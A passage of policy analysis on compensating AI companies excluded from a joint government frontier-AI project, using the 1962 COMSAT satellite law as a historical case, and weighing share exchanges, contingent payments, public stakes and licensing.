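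The most promising way to reduce the cost is to make part of the payment depend on later events. Drug companies often do this when they buy a firm whose medicine is still in trials. They pay some money at once and more if regulators approve the drug. As the earlier section on the size of payments showed, a deal may fail because a firm expects far more from AI than the government does. If part of the payment depends on how well AI does, this disagreement saves the government money, because the firm expects that part to be worth more than the government expects it to cost.

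Investors price the imaginary developer described earlier at $1,240 billion because they see a 50% chance of $400 billion in yearly profits. The government, like the tribunal, thinks the chance is 20%. It offers $310 billion now and a further $3,000 billion in five years if the profits appear. To investors, the conditional payment is worth about $930 billion today, so the whole offer matches the market price. The government expects that payment to cost only about $370 billion in today's money, so it expects the whole deal to cost $680 billion. If the profits do appear, the government will owe the $3,000 billion, but the profits would then be worth $4,000 billion, valued at ten times the yearly amount.

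Because the joint project would set its own prices, it could sell its models cheaply, or give them away to hospitals and schools, and never report a profit large enough to trigger the payment to former owners. The former owners would therefore want the contract to base the payment on a measure that the project can't easily control, such as total spending on AI across the member countries. They would also lose $3 trillion if the project missed the five-year deadline, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against any pause in development that might delay it. A later deadline, or one extended by the length of any safety pause, would weaken that reason.

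## COMSAT: half of a satellite monopoly reserved for the existing carriers

A payment that grows with a project's profits gives former owners part of what a shareholder has. Congress went further with COMSAT, the Communications Satellite Corporation, by reserving shares for the existing telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers. COMSAT was a chartered monopoly, a private company created by law and given the sole right to run a service under public rules.

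Smith (1968) recounts in *An Exploration of the Communications Satellite Corporation* that AT&T, the largest carrier, asked in 1960 for exclusive rights to set up a commercial satellite service between the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Members of Congress were unwilling to give one company a monopoly in space so quickly. AT&T continued its research anyway, and in July 1961 it signed an agreement with NASA, the American space agency. AT&T's laboratories built the Telstar satellite at the company's expense, and NASA launched it in July 1962. Seven weeks later Congress passed a law that kept AT&T from running an international satellite system of its own.

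### Three plans for owning the satellites

Legislators were arguing about satellites before anyone had introduced a bill. Shifflet (1985) notes in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* that five congressional committees held 21 days of hearings on the subject in the summer of 1961.

Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma sponsored the first bill, in January 1962, which would have given the whole system to the carriers. They supported it strongly, and so did the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated them. The FCC thought only one system was feasible and satellites would add to cables and radio instead of replacing them. It also thought the carriers knew best what they and their foreign partners needed. Lee Loevinger, who worked on the Kennedy administration's proposal, later told the COMSAT History Project that Kerr essentially wanted to turn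 the system over to AT&T.

President Kennedy's bill followed in February. It also proposed a private company but would have sold part of the stock to the public. Kennedy reasoned that the government was creating a monopoly, using technology it had helped develop, and could not in good conscience let a few existing companies own all of the new company.

Later that month Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee and his allies proposed public ownership. They argued that taxpayers had already paid for much of the research, and that a government agency could take guidance from the State Department when it dealt with other countries. One opponent of private ownership predicted that AT&T would dominate a private monopoly, which would then neglect new technology to protect its investment in older equipment. This fear was reasonable, because AT&T had a lot of money in undersea cables.

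Aerospace companies also wanted a part in the system. Lockheed had suggested a company owned jointly by the communications and space-equipment industries, which would have made the carriers share the system with firms that had no experience carrying telephone calls.

The law that passed was close to Kennedy's bill. Levin (1965) writes in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* that Congress refused to give the carriers the whole system but also rejected every plan to exclude them. Shifflet thinks fear of falling behind the Soviet Union in space pushed legislators into a compromise they might otherwise have debated for much longer.

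### The terms of the Act

The U.S. Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* contains eight rules that mattered to the carriers.

| Rule | What it gave the carriers | What it guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the shares reserved for carriers that the FCC approved | First claim on half of the company | Carriers together owning more than half |
| Carriers elect six of the fifteen directors | A say in COMSAT's plans and prices | A carrier majority on the board |
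| No carrier may vote for more than three directors | Seats for carriers other than AT&T | AT&T filling all six |
| The President appoints three directors, with the Senate's consent | Nothing | Owners ignoring the public interest |
| No other shareholder may own more than 10% | No outside investor as large as AT&T | A single investor, such as an aerospace company, taking control of the public's half |
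| All approved carriers get equal access at reasonable charges | Use of the satellites, whether or not they held shares | AT&T getting better terms than its rivals |
| The FCC must ensure competition in buying equipment | A chance for those with factories to bid | Orders going automatically to AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric |
| The FCC may make one carrier sell shares to another at a fair price | A way in for carriers that missed the first sale | A large carrier buying up the reserved half |

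The limit on voting mattered because AT&T ended up with about 58% of the carriers' shares. Under ordinary majority voting, it could have chosen all six carrier directors. The Act required cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder concentrate its votes on a few candidates, but AT&T could still have been sure of four. The limit reduced this to three, a fifth of the full board. Even if all six carrier directors agreed, they needed two more votes for a majority, from the President's appointees or the directors elected by the public.

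The 10% cap did not apply to carriers, so AT&T could own 29% of COMSAT, while a non-carrier such as Lockheed could own no more than 10%. Only the FCC's power to order a sale prevented AT&T from buying more of the reserved half, and the FCC could use that power only if another carrier applied for shares.

The FCC let a carrier charge its customers enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its "rate base", roughly the capital it had invested in serving the public. The Act excluded COMSAT's ordinary shares from the rate base. Otherwise, telephone customers would have guaranteed the carriers a return on those shares. But the Act allowed the FCC to include COMSAT's bonds and non-voting securities, so a carrier could lend money to COMSAT with less risk than an ordinary investor.

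Carriers had a reason to prefer cables even when satellites were cheaper, because a cable that a carrier laid itself went into its rate base and earned a return, while its COMSAT shares did not. When the carriers wanted to lay a fifth transatlantic telephone cable in the late 1960s, the FCC pressed them to fill satellite circuits at the same rate as the new cable.

Congress also reserved the right to change or repeal the Act at any time, so the rules of the company the carriers were buying into could change. Congress changed those rules in 1969.

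### The filibuster

The reserved shares satisfied the carriers but angered some senators. Ten Democrats opposed the bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *Turning Point*, and filibustered it in August 1962. Led by Wayne Morse of Oregon, they called it a "giveaway", mainly to AT&T, Time's *The Congress* reported that month.

Bernard Fensterwald, who ran the staff of Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee and organised the filibuster, explained the reasons for it in Seavey's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985). He recalled that the government had spent about $2 billion on research and was about to give the results to a company that AT&T would dominate. He thought that if the results had to go to private industry, several companies should compete. He considered the division of shares between carriers and the public basically "cosmetic", although he admitted that it was better than giving AT&T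 everything.

To end a filibuster, the Senate then needed two-thirds of the senators voting, which it had last managed in 1927. Southern senators were the main obstacle, because they used filibusters themselves to block civil rights laws. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, persuaded them to support the motion to end this one or not to interfere, with help from Kerr, whose own bill would have given the carriers everything. The motion passed on 14 August by 63 votes to 27, three more than it needed, according to Time.

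The bill itself was never that close to defeat. The next day the Senate set aside an amendment to create a government-owned satellite authority by 73 to 13, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 327*. Kefauver then tried to stop carriers from putting COMSAT's non-voting securities in their rate bases, and lost by 72 to 14. The Senate passed the bill by 66 to 11, and the House accepted the final version by 372 to 10. Voteview also records these three votes.

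Fensterwald remembered the opponents coming much closer to winning. He said they had planned to keep talking past 30 June, when many government powers would expire unless the Senate renewed them, and had given up the floor just before they would have won. But the Senate's list of *Cloture Motions* shows only one attempt to end debate on the satellite bill, in August. Fensterwald was speaking 23 years later and may have combined two episodes. He also remembered 22 or 23 senators taking part, about twice as many as the Senate's historians count.

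Morse and Kefauver wanted public ownership, so they would probably have fought any private company, but AT&T's shares gave them their best argument. The government needed a week of the Senate's time to overcome it. In return, the government got the carriers' consent and the help of Kerr, who might otherwise have opposed the bill from the other side. That was a good trade in 1962, but it could be a worse one for a joint AI project that depends on a treaty, since the US Senate approves treaties only by a two-thirds vote. Senators who thought the project too generous to AI companies could join those who disliked it for other reasons and block it.

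### The share sale

COMSAT sold its shares on 2 June 1964, at $20 each, and investors ordered more on the first day than it was offering. The company received about $196 million after costs, according to COMSAT's history of its first ten years. A group of 385 financial firms sold the public's half to more than 130,000 people. The carriers' half went to 163 companies, but two of them bought most of it.

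| Buyer | Shares (million) | Cost ($ million) | Part of COMSAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AT&T | 2.9 | 58 | 29% |
| ITT | 1.05 | 21 | 10.5% |
| 161 other carriers | 1.05 | 21 | 10.5% |
| The public | 5 | 100 | 50% |

The carriers paid for these shares, so the shares themselves were not compensation. Congress gave the carriers a guaranteed chance to buy, whose financial value depended on how much more the shares were worth than their price. If investors would have paid $30 a share, for example, AT&T's right to buy 2.9 million shares at $20 was worth $29 million. If investors would have paid only $20, the right was worth nothing except for the influence that came with the shares. AT&T had yearly revenue of around $10 billion, so neither sum would have given it much reason to drop a serious objection.

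COMSAT also paid no dividend until 1970, so a carrier that wanted money from its shares sooner had to sell them.

At the first annual meeting, in September 1964, the carriers filled their six seats on the board with three men from AT&T, two from ITT and the president of the Hawaiian Telephone Company. COMSAT had already made an important technical choice without them in April, when it ordered its first satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft. Early Bird would stay about 22,300 miles above one point on the equator, while AT&T's Telstar had flown much lower and moved across the sky. COMSAT's later satellites followed the Hughes approach, even though AT&T now had three directors.

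### Who could sell to customers

A television network that wanted to send pictures to Europe, or an airline that wanted a permanent line to London, could rent a circuit from a carrier. In the spring of 1965, once Early Bird was in orbit, press agencies, a newspaper, a television network and an airline approached the FCC about renting circuits directly from COMSAT.

The Act allowed COMSAT to serve carriers and other "authorized users", but did not define that term. AT&T, ITT and other carriers argued that COMSAT could sell only to carriers and perhaps the government. COMSAT wanted to serve the government on request, and other customers whenever the FCC found this to be in the public interest. The carriers could not keep COMSAT from arguing against them, even though they owned half of it and had six people on its board.

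In July 1966 the FCC (1966) rejected the carriers' reading of the law but adopted most of what they wanted as policy. COMSAT would be primarily a "carrier's carrier", renting satellite circuits to the carriers, which would rent them to everyone else. It could sell directly to other customers only in unique or exceptional circumstances, for example if the carriers refused a reasonable request or a customer needed a custom-built service. The FCC would decide case by case.

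Leased circuits, which are lines that one customer rents full time, brought the carriers about $35 million in 1965, or 16% of all overseas revenue. They mattered most to the companies that carried telegrams and data, which took in $20.2 million from leased circuits that year and made about $20.3 million in total pre-tax profit. Because the circuits cost little to run, the FCC feared that losing this business could wipe out nearly all of these companies' profits. The companies might then have raised prices for people who sent ordinary telegrams, to make up for what a few large customers had saved.

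The FCC's other concern was fairness to the carriers, which could not launch their own international satellites and had to rent from COMSAT. The FCC thought it wrong to make them depend on COMSAT while letting COMSAT "siphon the most profitable part of the business from them". In return, it expected the carriers to cut their own prices promptly to reflect cheaper satellite circuits, and said it would act if they didn't.

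The dispute also shows how little the shares protected the carriers. ITT owned 10.5% of COMSAT. If $1 million of profit had moved from ITT to COMSAT, ITT would have lost $1 million as a carrier and regained only $105,000 as a shareholder. AT&T, with 29%, would have regained $290,000. Both might have regained even less, because COMSAT planned to charge carriers and other customers about the same price, and the FCC expected COMSAT's revenue to be similar whichever group it served. Consistent with these incentives, ITT's overseas subsidiary filed a complaint with the FCC while two ITT directors sat on COMSAT's board.

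The government was the largest customer, accounting for over 70% of leased-circuit revenue. The FCC nevertheless let it buy directly from COMSAT only for a special need or a national interest that the carriers could not meet. The best-known case was NASA's Apollo programme, which needed links to tracking ships and remote islands. In 1969 officials considered moving that contract to a carrier. According to a letter attached to Clark's *Memorandum for Mr. Whitehead* (1969), they decided against it because a carrier would add nothing and might put the service at risk.

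The FCC was still revising the limit on direct sales in the mid-1980s, when Western Union International and others challenged its decisions in a federal appeals court. Judge Kenneth Starr reviewed the case in *Western Union International, Inc*.

The carriers also gained a share of the earth stations, the large antennas that send and receive a satellite's signals. In 1965 the FCC had put COMSAT in sole charge of the first three American stations, but in 1966 it gave the carriers half of each station. AT&T got 28.5% of those on the mainland. COMSAT's *Report to the President and the Congress for the Calendar Year 1968* (1969) explains that this hurt because whoever controls the earth stations controls access to the satellites. On the Pacific island of Guam, the two sides could not agree on joint ownership and filed competing applications to build a station.

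### The carriers sell, and AT&T stays

ITT began selling its COMSAT shares soon after these rulings. It sold 235,000 in May 1967 and another 716,250 in 1968, which left it with about a tenth of its original holding. Its two directors resigned from COMSAT's board in June and December 1968. By then ITT had sold about four-fifths of all the shares sold by the carriers, but many smaller carriers were selling too.

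| Date | Carriers with shares | Carriers' part of COMSAT | AT&T's part of the carriers' shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June 1964 | 163 | 50% | 58% |
| End of 1968 | 117 | 38% | 76% |
| End of 1972 | about 60 | about 30% | about 97% |

Seavey remarked in the interview with Fensterwald that the international carriers made a lot of money when they sold their COMSAT shares, which would be reason enough to sell. The timing also fits another explanation. By 1967 the carriers had the FCC's protection against direct sales and half of the earth stations, and they didn't need to own shares to keep either.

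In February 1969 Congress passed an amendment that tied the number of carrier directors roughly to the carriers' share of the stock. COMSAT had recommended the change because its founders had promised Congress that it would. At the next annual meeting the public would elect eight directors and the carriers four. Congress had reserved half the shares for the carriers to give the whole industry a stake, but AT&T was becoming the only carrier that held them.

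That became a serious problem when COMSAT planned to provide satellite service within the United States, where AT&T had most of the telephone business. AT&T wanted to lease capacity on COMSAT's satellites for its domestic calls. COMSAT also wanted to join MCI Communications and Lockheed in a new company that would sell satellite services to everyone except AT&T. AT&T would have been COMSAT's largest shareholder, one of its most important customers and a competitor of its new venture. AT&T's three representatives on COMSAT's board could have learned the venture's prices and plans before the venture's customers did.

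In June 1972 the FCC rejected the lease as proposed and told COMSAT it could either serve AT&T and other carriers at standard rates or run a satellite system for other customers. COMSAT objected. In December the FCC let it do both, on conditions that COMSAT News (1973), the company's magazine, describes. AT&T could still nominate directors, but only people with no past or present connection to AT&T, so it had to replace all three. COMSAT had to put its domestic business in a separate subsidiary and write rules to keep AT&T's nominees out of decisions about the joint venture.

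The FCC also restricted how AT&T could use the satellites. At first AT&T could use them only for services in which it faced no competition, such as ordinary long-distance calls, and for certain government lines. If it wanted to offer competitive services by satellite, it had to sell its 29% of COMSAT within three years of starting to use domestic satellites, or present an acceptable plan for doing so. The FCC said Congress's original reasons for encouraging AT&T to own shares no longer applied.

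Three commissioners had doubts about this. The chairman, Dean Burch, said he found "carving up the marketplace" abhorrent in principle, but accepted the limits on AT&T as a practical necessity. The FCC was using satellite business that AT&T wanted as an incentive for it to give up the shares, which Congress had used to settle a dispute ten years earlier.

### Acquiescence or influence?

The shares probably helped persuade the carriers to accept the compromise in 1962. The carriers had backed a bill that gave them the whole system, yet the organised resistance to the compromise came from senators who thought it gave the carriers too much. Two years later, 163 carriers invested $100 million in COMSAT, and they also became its customers. COMSAT was leasing out 73 circuits at the end of 1966 and 941 at the end of 1968, most of them to carriers that could have tried to keep their traffic on cables.

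The shares were only one reason the carriers cooperated. Carriers were guaranteed access to the satellites even if they bought no shares, and they needed the capacity. Early Bird alone increased the number of transatlantic telephone circuits by nearly two-thirds. The carriers also had little chance of getting a better law, because Congress had already turned down AT&T's request for exclusive rights and the President opposed ownership by the carriers alone. A small concession may therefore have covered their indifference payment, since they were unlikely to win and the loss they were trying to avoid was modest.

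The bargain ended the dispute over who would own the satellites, but the carriers then fought COMSAT at the FCC over customers, prices and earth stations while still owning close to half of the company.

The carriers gained some influence over a competitor, but less than Fensterwald believed. He said AT&T came to dominate COMSAT because it was by far the most powerful owner. But COMSAT asked for the right to sell directly to AT&T's customers and joined a venture with MCI, which was trying to break into AT&T's business. It would hardly have done either if AT&T had dominated it. AT&T's directors could learn about such plans early and argue against them, but they could not stop them. In 1972 the FCC was concerned enough about AT&T's influence to remove its people from the board, which suggests that early knowledge and a voice in meetings were valuable even without control.

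The carriers' best protection was the rule that COMSAT had to sell through them. It preserved their relationship with customers and cost them nothing. Someone who called London in 1967 dealt with AT&T whether the call went by cable or by satellite, and most of AT&T's business was domestic anyway. Because the carriers kept their customers and their domestic business, Congress could satisfy them with a right to buy shares at the same price as everyone else. An excluded AI developer would keep far less, and would be unlikely to accept compensation it had to pay for.

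## Shares in an AI project

Under Forethought's plan of January 2026, AI companies would pay for their shares, as the American carriers did in 1964. The joint project would sell 23% of its equity in stages to companies, individuals and non-founding countries. The United States would own 52% and the eight other founders would own 15% between them, with all nine investing in proportion to their shares. Countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed not to train frontier models, would receive the last 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.

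Under Forethought's plan, companies that bought shares would get part of the profits but no votes. They would have no seat on the board of governors, which is for countries that account for more than 1% of the investment. Forethought keeps companies off the board to make the plan more acceptable to governments. Selling them shares would win over the private sector and raise more capital.

Shares bought at full price are not compensation, as at COMSAT, though a company may value the chance to invest in a monopoly it can't otherwise profit from. Forethought's draft treaty lets companies and individuals in general buy shares, but it invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members. A ban could push an excluded company below that threshold. The developer in the earlier example would fall below it, to $600 billion, without frontier development.

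The carriers that invested in COMSAT, which managed the Intelsat system, got more for their money than a company holding shares in Forethought's project would. The carriers' directors could hear about a new venture early and argue against it, while the company would learn of a price cut at the same time as its customers.

### Votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought modelled its proposed weighted voting on Intelsat's. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from its telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. New members could receive no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

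Important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, 8.5% was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, which meant the Europeans could delay the Americans but not block them indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

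These rules were temporary, and the permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. Forethought's treaty would be temporary too, with a permanent version due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Governments would therefore already have promised to renegotiate the terms of any shares a company bought.

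Under Forethought's rules, the United States could settle most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Shares owned by companies and individuals would carry no votes. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, voting shares would make up at most 77% of the total, and the American 52% would be at least 67.5% of those, which is more than two-thirds. America's allies would then lose their veto over deployment.

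Forethought's note prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but its draft treaty leaves that condition out. The treaty could instead require approval from holders of two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes. The founders own 67%, so they would need to be almost unanimous unless other countries supported them. Either way, allied governments have a reason to care how many shares go to companies.

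### Exchanging company shares for project shares

Governments could give the 23% to the owners of excluded firms instead of selling it. Suppose the project is worth $2,000 billion and the owners have claims of $3,000 billion, a little more than the cautious tribunal total in the earlier estimate. The 23% would be worth $460 billion and cover about 15% of the claims. The project would have to be worth about $13,000 billion to cover them all.

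| Total claims ($ billion) | Part covered if the project is worth $2,000 billion | Project value needed to cover everything ($ billion) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 (money invested plus a return) | 61% | 3,300 |
| 3,000 | 15% | 13,000 |
| 6,650 (market price) | 7% | 28,900 |

At the market price total, someone who handed over an Anthropic share worth $111.50 would get project shares worth less than $8.

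The old owners get only 23% of the project, so it has to be worth more than four times their claims to compensate them fully. In an ordinary merger, owners who contributed businesses worth $3 trillion and received 23% of the combined company would expect their partners to contribute about $10 trillion, far more than governments are likely to invest. The exchange could still satisfy owners if a monopoly were worth far more than several competing developers because it could charge higher prices. But governments that set up a project to benefit the public may not allow those prices.

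The shares would not be free for taxpayers either. Forethought intended the project to sell them in stages to finance successive training runs. If the project gave them away, governments would have to provide that $460 billion themselves or train smaller models.

Companies might accept shares worth less than their full claims. The firm from the earlier example, worth $500 billion with frontier development and $200 billion without it, has a claim of $300 billion. That is a tenth of the $3,000 billion in total claims, so the firm would receive 2.3% of the project, or $46 billion in shares. Its shares would match its indifference payment of $115 billion if the project were worth $5,000 billion, well below the $13,000 billion needed to cover every claim.

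A more optimistic firm would want more compensation but might also value the shares more highly. The firm that expected to be worth $2,000 billion wanted $715 billion, so it would accept 2.3% only if it thought the project was worth about $31,000 billion. Its owners might think a monopoly on frontier AI was worth that much if people like themselves ran it, but they are less likely to think so when nine governments run it. Owners who expect a lot from AI but little from the project would prefer cash.

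### What restrictions do to a share's value

Governments would probably attach conditions to these shares. To see what the conditions cost a holder, suppose the project has a 20% chance of being worth $10 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing, so that it is worth $2 trillion on average. The firm's 2.3% will be worth either $230 billion or nothing, or $46 billion on average.

| Terms of the shares | Average value to the firm ($ billion) |
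|---|---:|
| With votes, free to sell | 46 |
| Without votes | 41 |
| Without votes, and capped at $100 billion | 18 |
| Without votes, capped, and no sale for five years | 14 |

The table's 10% discount for shares without votes is an assumption, and the real discount could be larger because the governments that vote are also customers. If the United States used its majority to cut the project's prices and yearly profits fell by $100 billion, the American government would lose up to $52 billion in dividends, but its agencies, companies and citizens would pay less for AI. The firm would lose up to $2.3 billion and would recover it only if it bought a lot of the project's AI itself.

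A $100 billion cap takes away more than half the value of shares worth $46 billion. Nearly all of their value comes from the unlikely case in which the project succeeds enormously, which is when the cap applies.

Delaying the right to sell shares costs less. The last row assumes the firm wants a return of 15% a year instead of 10% on shares it can't sell. Governments would have good reason to delay sales, because a company that has sold its shares no longer gains from defending the project. ITT sold most of its COMSAT shares within about four years. But a lender can't repay its own debts with shares it has to keep, and staff who had planned to sell theirs would also have to wait.

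### Leaving development in companies

A government could avoid the exchange by leaving frontier AI to private companies and letting the rest of the world buy shares in them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that investors from almost any country be able to own shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thought the existing industry was already fairly close to this model.

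His paper takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With several, no developer is excluded or needs compensation, but they keep racing. With one, the United States might license only that developer, or hinder its rivals, while it bought them up. The rivals' owners could take its shares as payment. If all five American businesses merged at their market prices, their owners would have all of the new company instead of 23% of a government project. The new company would need to be worth only as much as the five were separately for the owners to lose nothing, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

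Some shares could carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world can buy shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI. Investors from any single country might own up to 20%.

The main argument for the model is that it improves incentives. If politicians and wealthy people own part of the company, they lose money when a government confiscates it, so they have a personal reason to protect its property rights. A rival country can share in the profits and have some say without building its own AGI, which might make it a little less eager to race, though Bostrom doesn't expect it to give up its own projects now. The companies would also be easier to persuade, since he thinks they would rather run their own AGI efforts than do contract work for an international project.

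Bostrom compares this with multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries where the law is unreliable. He would strengthen the protection by spreading data centres across several countries. Foreign governments might also hold keys that let a large enough group of them switch off the company's computers if the United States tried to seize the company.

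The same incentives could make it hard to restrain the company. Bostrom would let the host government block dangerous products and even stop the development of more advanced models. But a long halt would cost shareholders money, so if pension funds, foreign governments and members of Congress owned shares, they would have much the same reason to oppose a halt as to oppose confiscation.

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American national project. He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This comparison leaves out a joint project that gives shares to other countries, as Forethought's would. Bostrom concedes that such a project might seem more legitimate, and that other governments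 might dislike a company that pays most of its taxes to the United States.

Critics object that the model would reward founders and early investors, some of whom they think have made a catastrophe more likely. Amazon, for example, would keep a stake in Anthropic worth over $230 billion more than it paid. The critics argue that letting AI developers and their investors profit on this scale would be unfair and set a bad precedent.

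Bostrom has replied that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, for instance with an extra 10% on personal gains above $1 trillion. At today's valuations, hardly anyone would pay that. A much heavier tax would answer the objection better, but Bostrom also wants the government to promise investors that it won't impose special punitive taxes. The objection also applies to buyouts, because the money would go to the same shareholders.

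### Shares for the public

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies discussed the reverse, giving the public shares in the companies. On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). OpenAI and the administration had reportedly been discussing a stake for over a year without agreeing on terms (The Decoder, *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) found no legal mechanism for giving the public shares in AI companies.

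In July, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). The shares might go into Trump accounts, a government-backed investment scheme for children, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

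In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as sitting out the proposed public wealth fund. By October, Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, while OpenAI was still exploring ways to share its profits, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). Anthropic's pledge doesn't necessarily mean that it now accepts a government stake.

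At the market prices used earlier, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $100 billion and 5% of OpenAI about $62 billion. If all five American businesses gave 5%, the total would be roughly $330 billion, or a one-time amount of just under $1,000 for each American.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a share ten times as large. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A public commission would use the votes from this stock to block harmful decisions, and could slow AI down. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. A company like Google would have 90 days to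 separate its AI business from the rest. The split would also make the AI business easier to price for a buyout.

Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, which would give every American more than $1,000. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders admits that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount.

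Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, which they do until January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. So by early December, the most concrete result was Anthropic's voluntary pledge.

That pledge and Altman's suggestion show that some developers will give up a little ownership when they think it will improve their political position. Altman says the aim is to let Americans share in AI's gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possible motives, including government contracts and Trump's goodwill. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* adds that a government with a stake might be more willing to bail OpenAI out. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be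 seeking insurance against regulation.

If the gift is insurance against a ban, 5% is a modest premium. For the firm worth $500 billion, the gift comes to $25 billion, while a ban would cost $300 billion. The gift pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a ban by about eight percentage points. A firm that gives for this reason is paying to stay in business, so the size of its gift is weak evidence of what it would accept to leave.

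Public stakes could make a joint project harder to set up. A family with AI shares in a child's account would lose money from a ban, and so would a government that owned part of the companies it wanted to shut out. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns part of them. But if governments bought the companies out at market prices, the public would receive part of the payment, which might make the buyout easier to defend.

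### Owners who gain from speed

The project's shareholders will usually earn more if it releases its models sooner and sells them more widely. But one of the main reasons for creating a monopoly is to let the developer slow down.

If investors want a return of 10% a year, delaying all the profits of a $2,000 billion project by a year reduces its value by about $180 billion. Owners of the 23% pool lose about $42 billion of that.

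Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accident will make the project worthless. A shareholder who cares only about money will support a year's pause if it cuts that chance to 1% or less. A government that thinks the accident would cost the world $100 trillion should support the pause even if it cuts the chance only to 9%, because that reduction is worth $1 trillion, more than the $800 billion in benefits the public might lose by having AI later. The two would therefore disagree about any pause that cuts the risk to between 1% and 9%.

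Shareholders might be more cautious than this because, as Bostrom points out, AGI could affect its owners in ways that matter more to them than profit, and a catastrophe would hurt them along with everyone else. But a fund manager whose job depends on this year's returns may not act on these concerns. Bostrom also notes that it would be awkward for a listed company to tell investors it had given up billions of dollars for ethical reasons.

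The conflict is still milder in a monopoly than in a competitive industry. If a competing developer pauses for a year and loses half its value to rivals, even eliminating a 10% risk would not make up for the loss, so shareholders who think only about money would have to oppose the pause. A monopoly's shareholders would lose only the return they could have earned during the pause.

Taking away companies' votes gives limited protection, because they can still lobby the governments that vote, and those governments own shares too. The United States would lose about $95 billion from the year's delay, more than twice as much as everyone in the 23% pool together. A president counting on the dividends to pay for tax cuts might be easy to persuade. The two-thirds rule for releasing a model helps more, because it lets America's allies block a release, but they would also lose dividends by doing so.

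A cap on profits can make shareholders more cautious. Suppose the project can take a fast course, with a 50% chance of being worth $10,000 billion, or a slow one, with a 90% chance of being worth $4,000 billion, and is worth nothing if it fails. The firm with 2.3% expects $115 billion on average from the fast course and $83 billion from the slow one, so it will push for speed. If its shares can't pay more than $100 billion, the fast course is worth only $50 billion to it on average, while the slow one is still worth $83 billion.

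The firm would demand something in return for the cap, such as more cash at the start. Governments could also pay part of the claim in bonds they guarantee. These would pay the same amount whether the project released its next model this year or in three years.

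## Contracts, licences and access in place of money

A developer that swaps its frontier business for shares still has engineers with no frontier models to train and customers who want a better model. The joint project could offer the developer business instead. The project could hire the developer to build part of its systems, license it to sell products based on the project's models, or rent the developer's data centres. It could also leave the developer free to build AI below the frontier.

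Contracts to build the project's systems suit developers whose main asset is a research team, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A contract might cover training a whole model or a smaller job, such as preparing data. The project needs this work anyway, so the offer adds to its costs only if it pays more than the best bidder would have charged. The main danger is that engineers could take what they learned about a training run to another company or country.

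Licences suit firms with many customers. If a hospital pays an AI company $100 for a month's service, the company might pay the project $60 to use its model, spend $25 on its own software and support, and keep $15. This arrangement resembles the rule that made COMSAT sell through the carriers. The licence is worth little to the company unless the project promises not to sell to the same hospital for $60. By making that promise, the project gives up the profit it could have made by selling directly. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would own its models and could pass commercial rights to private companies only by a two-thirds vote.

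A licensee that sends questions to a model on the project's computers never gets a copy of the weights. But it could collect millions of answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation, or it could fail to notice one of its customers using the model to design a weapon. Giving licensees the weights would be far riskier, because the project could never be sure of getting every copy back.

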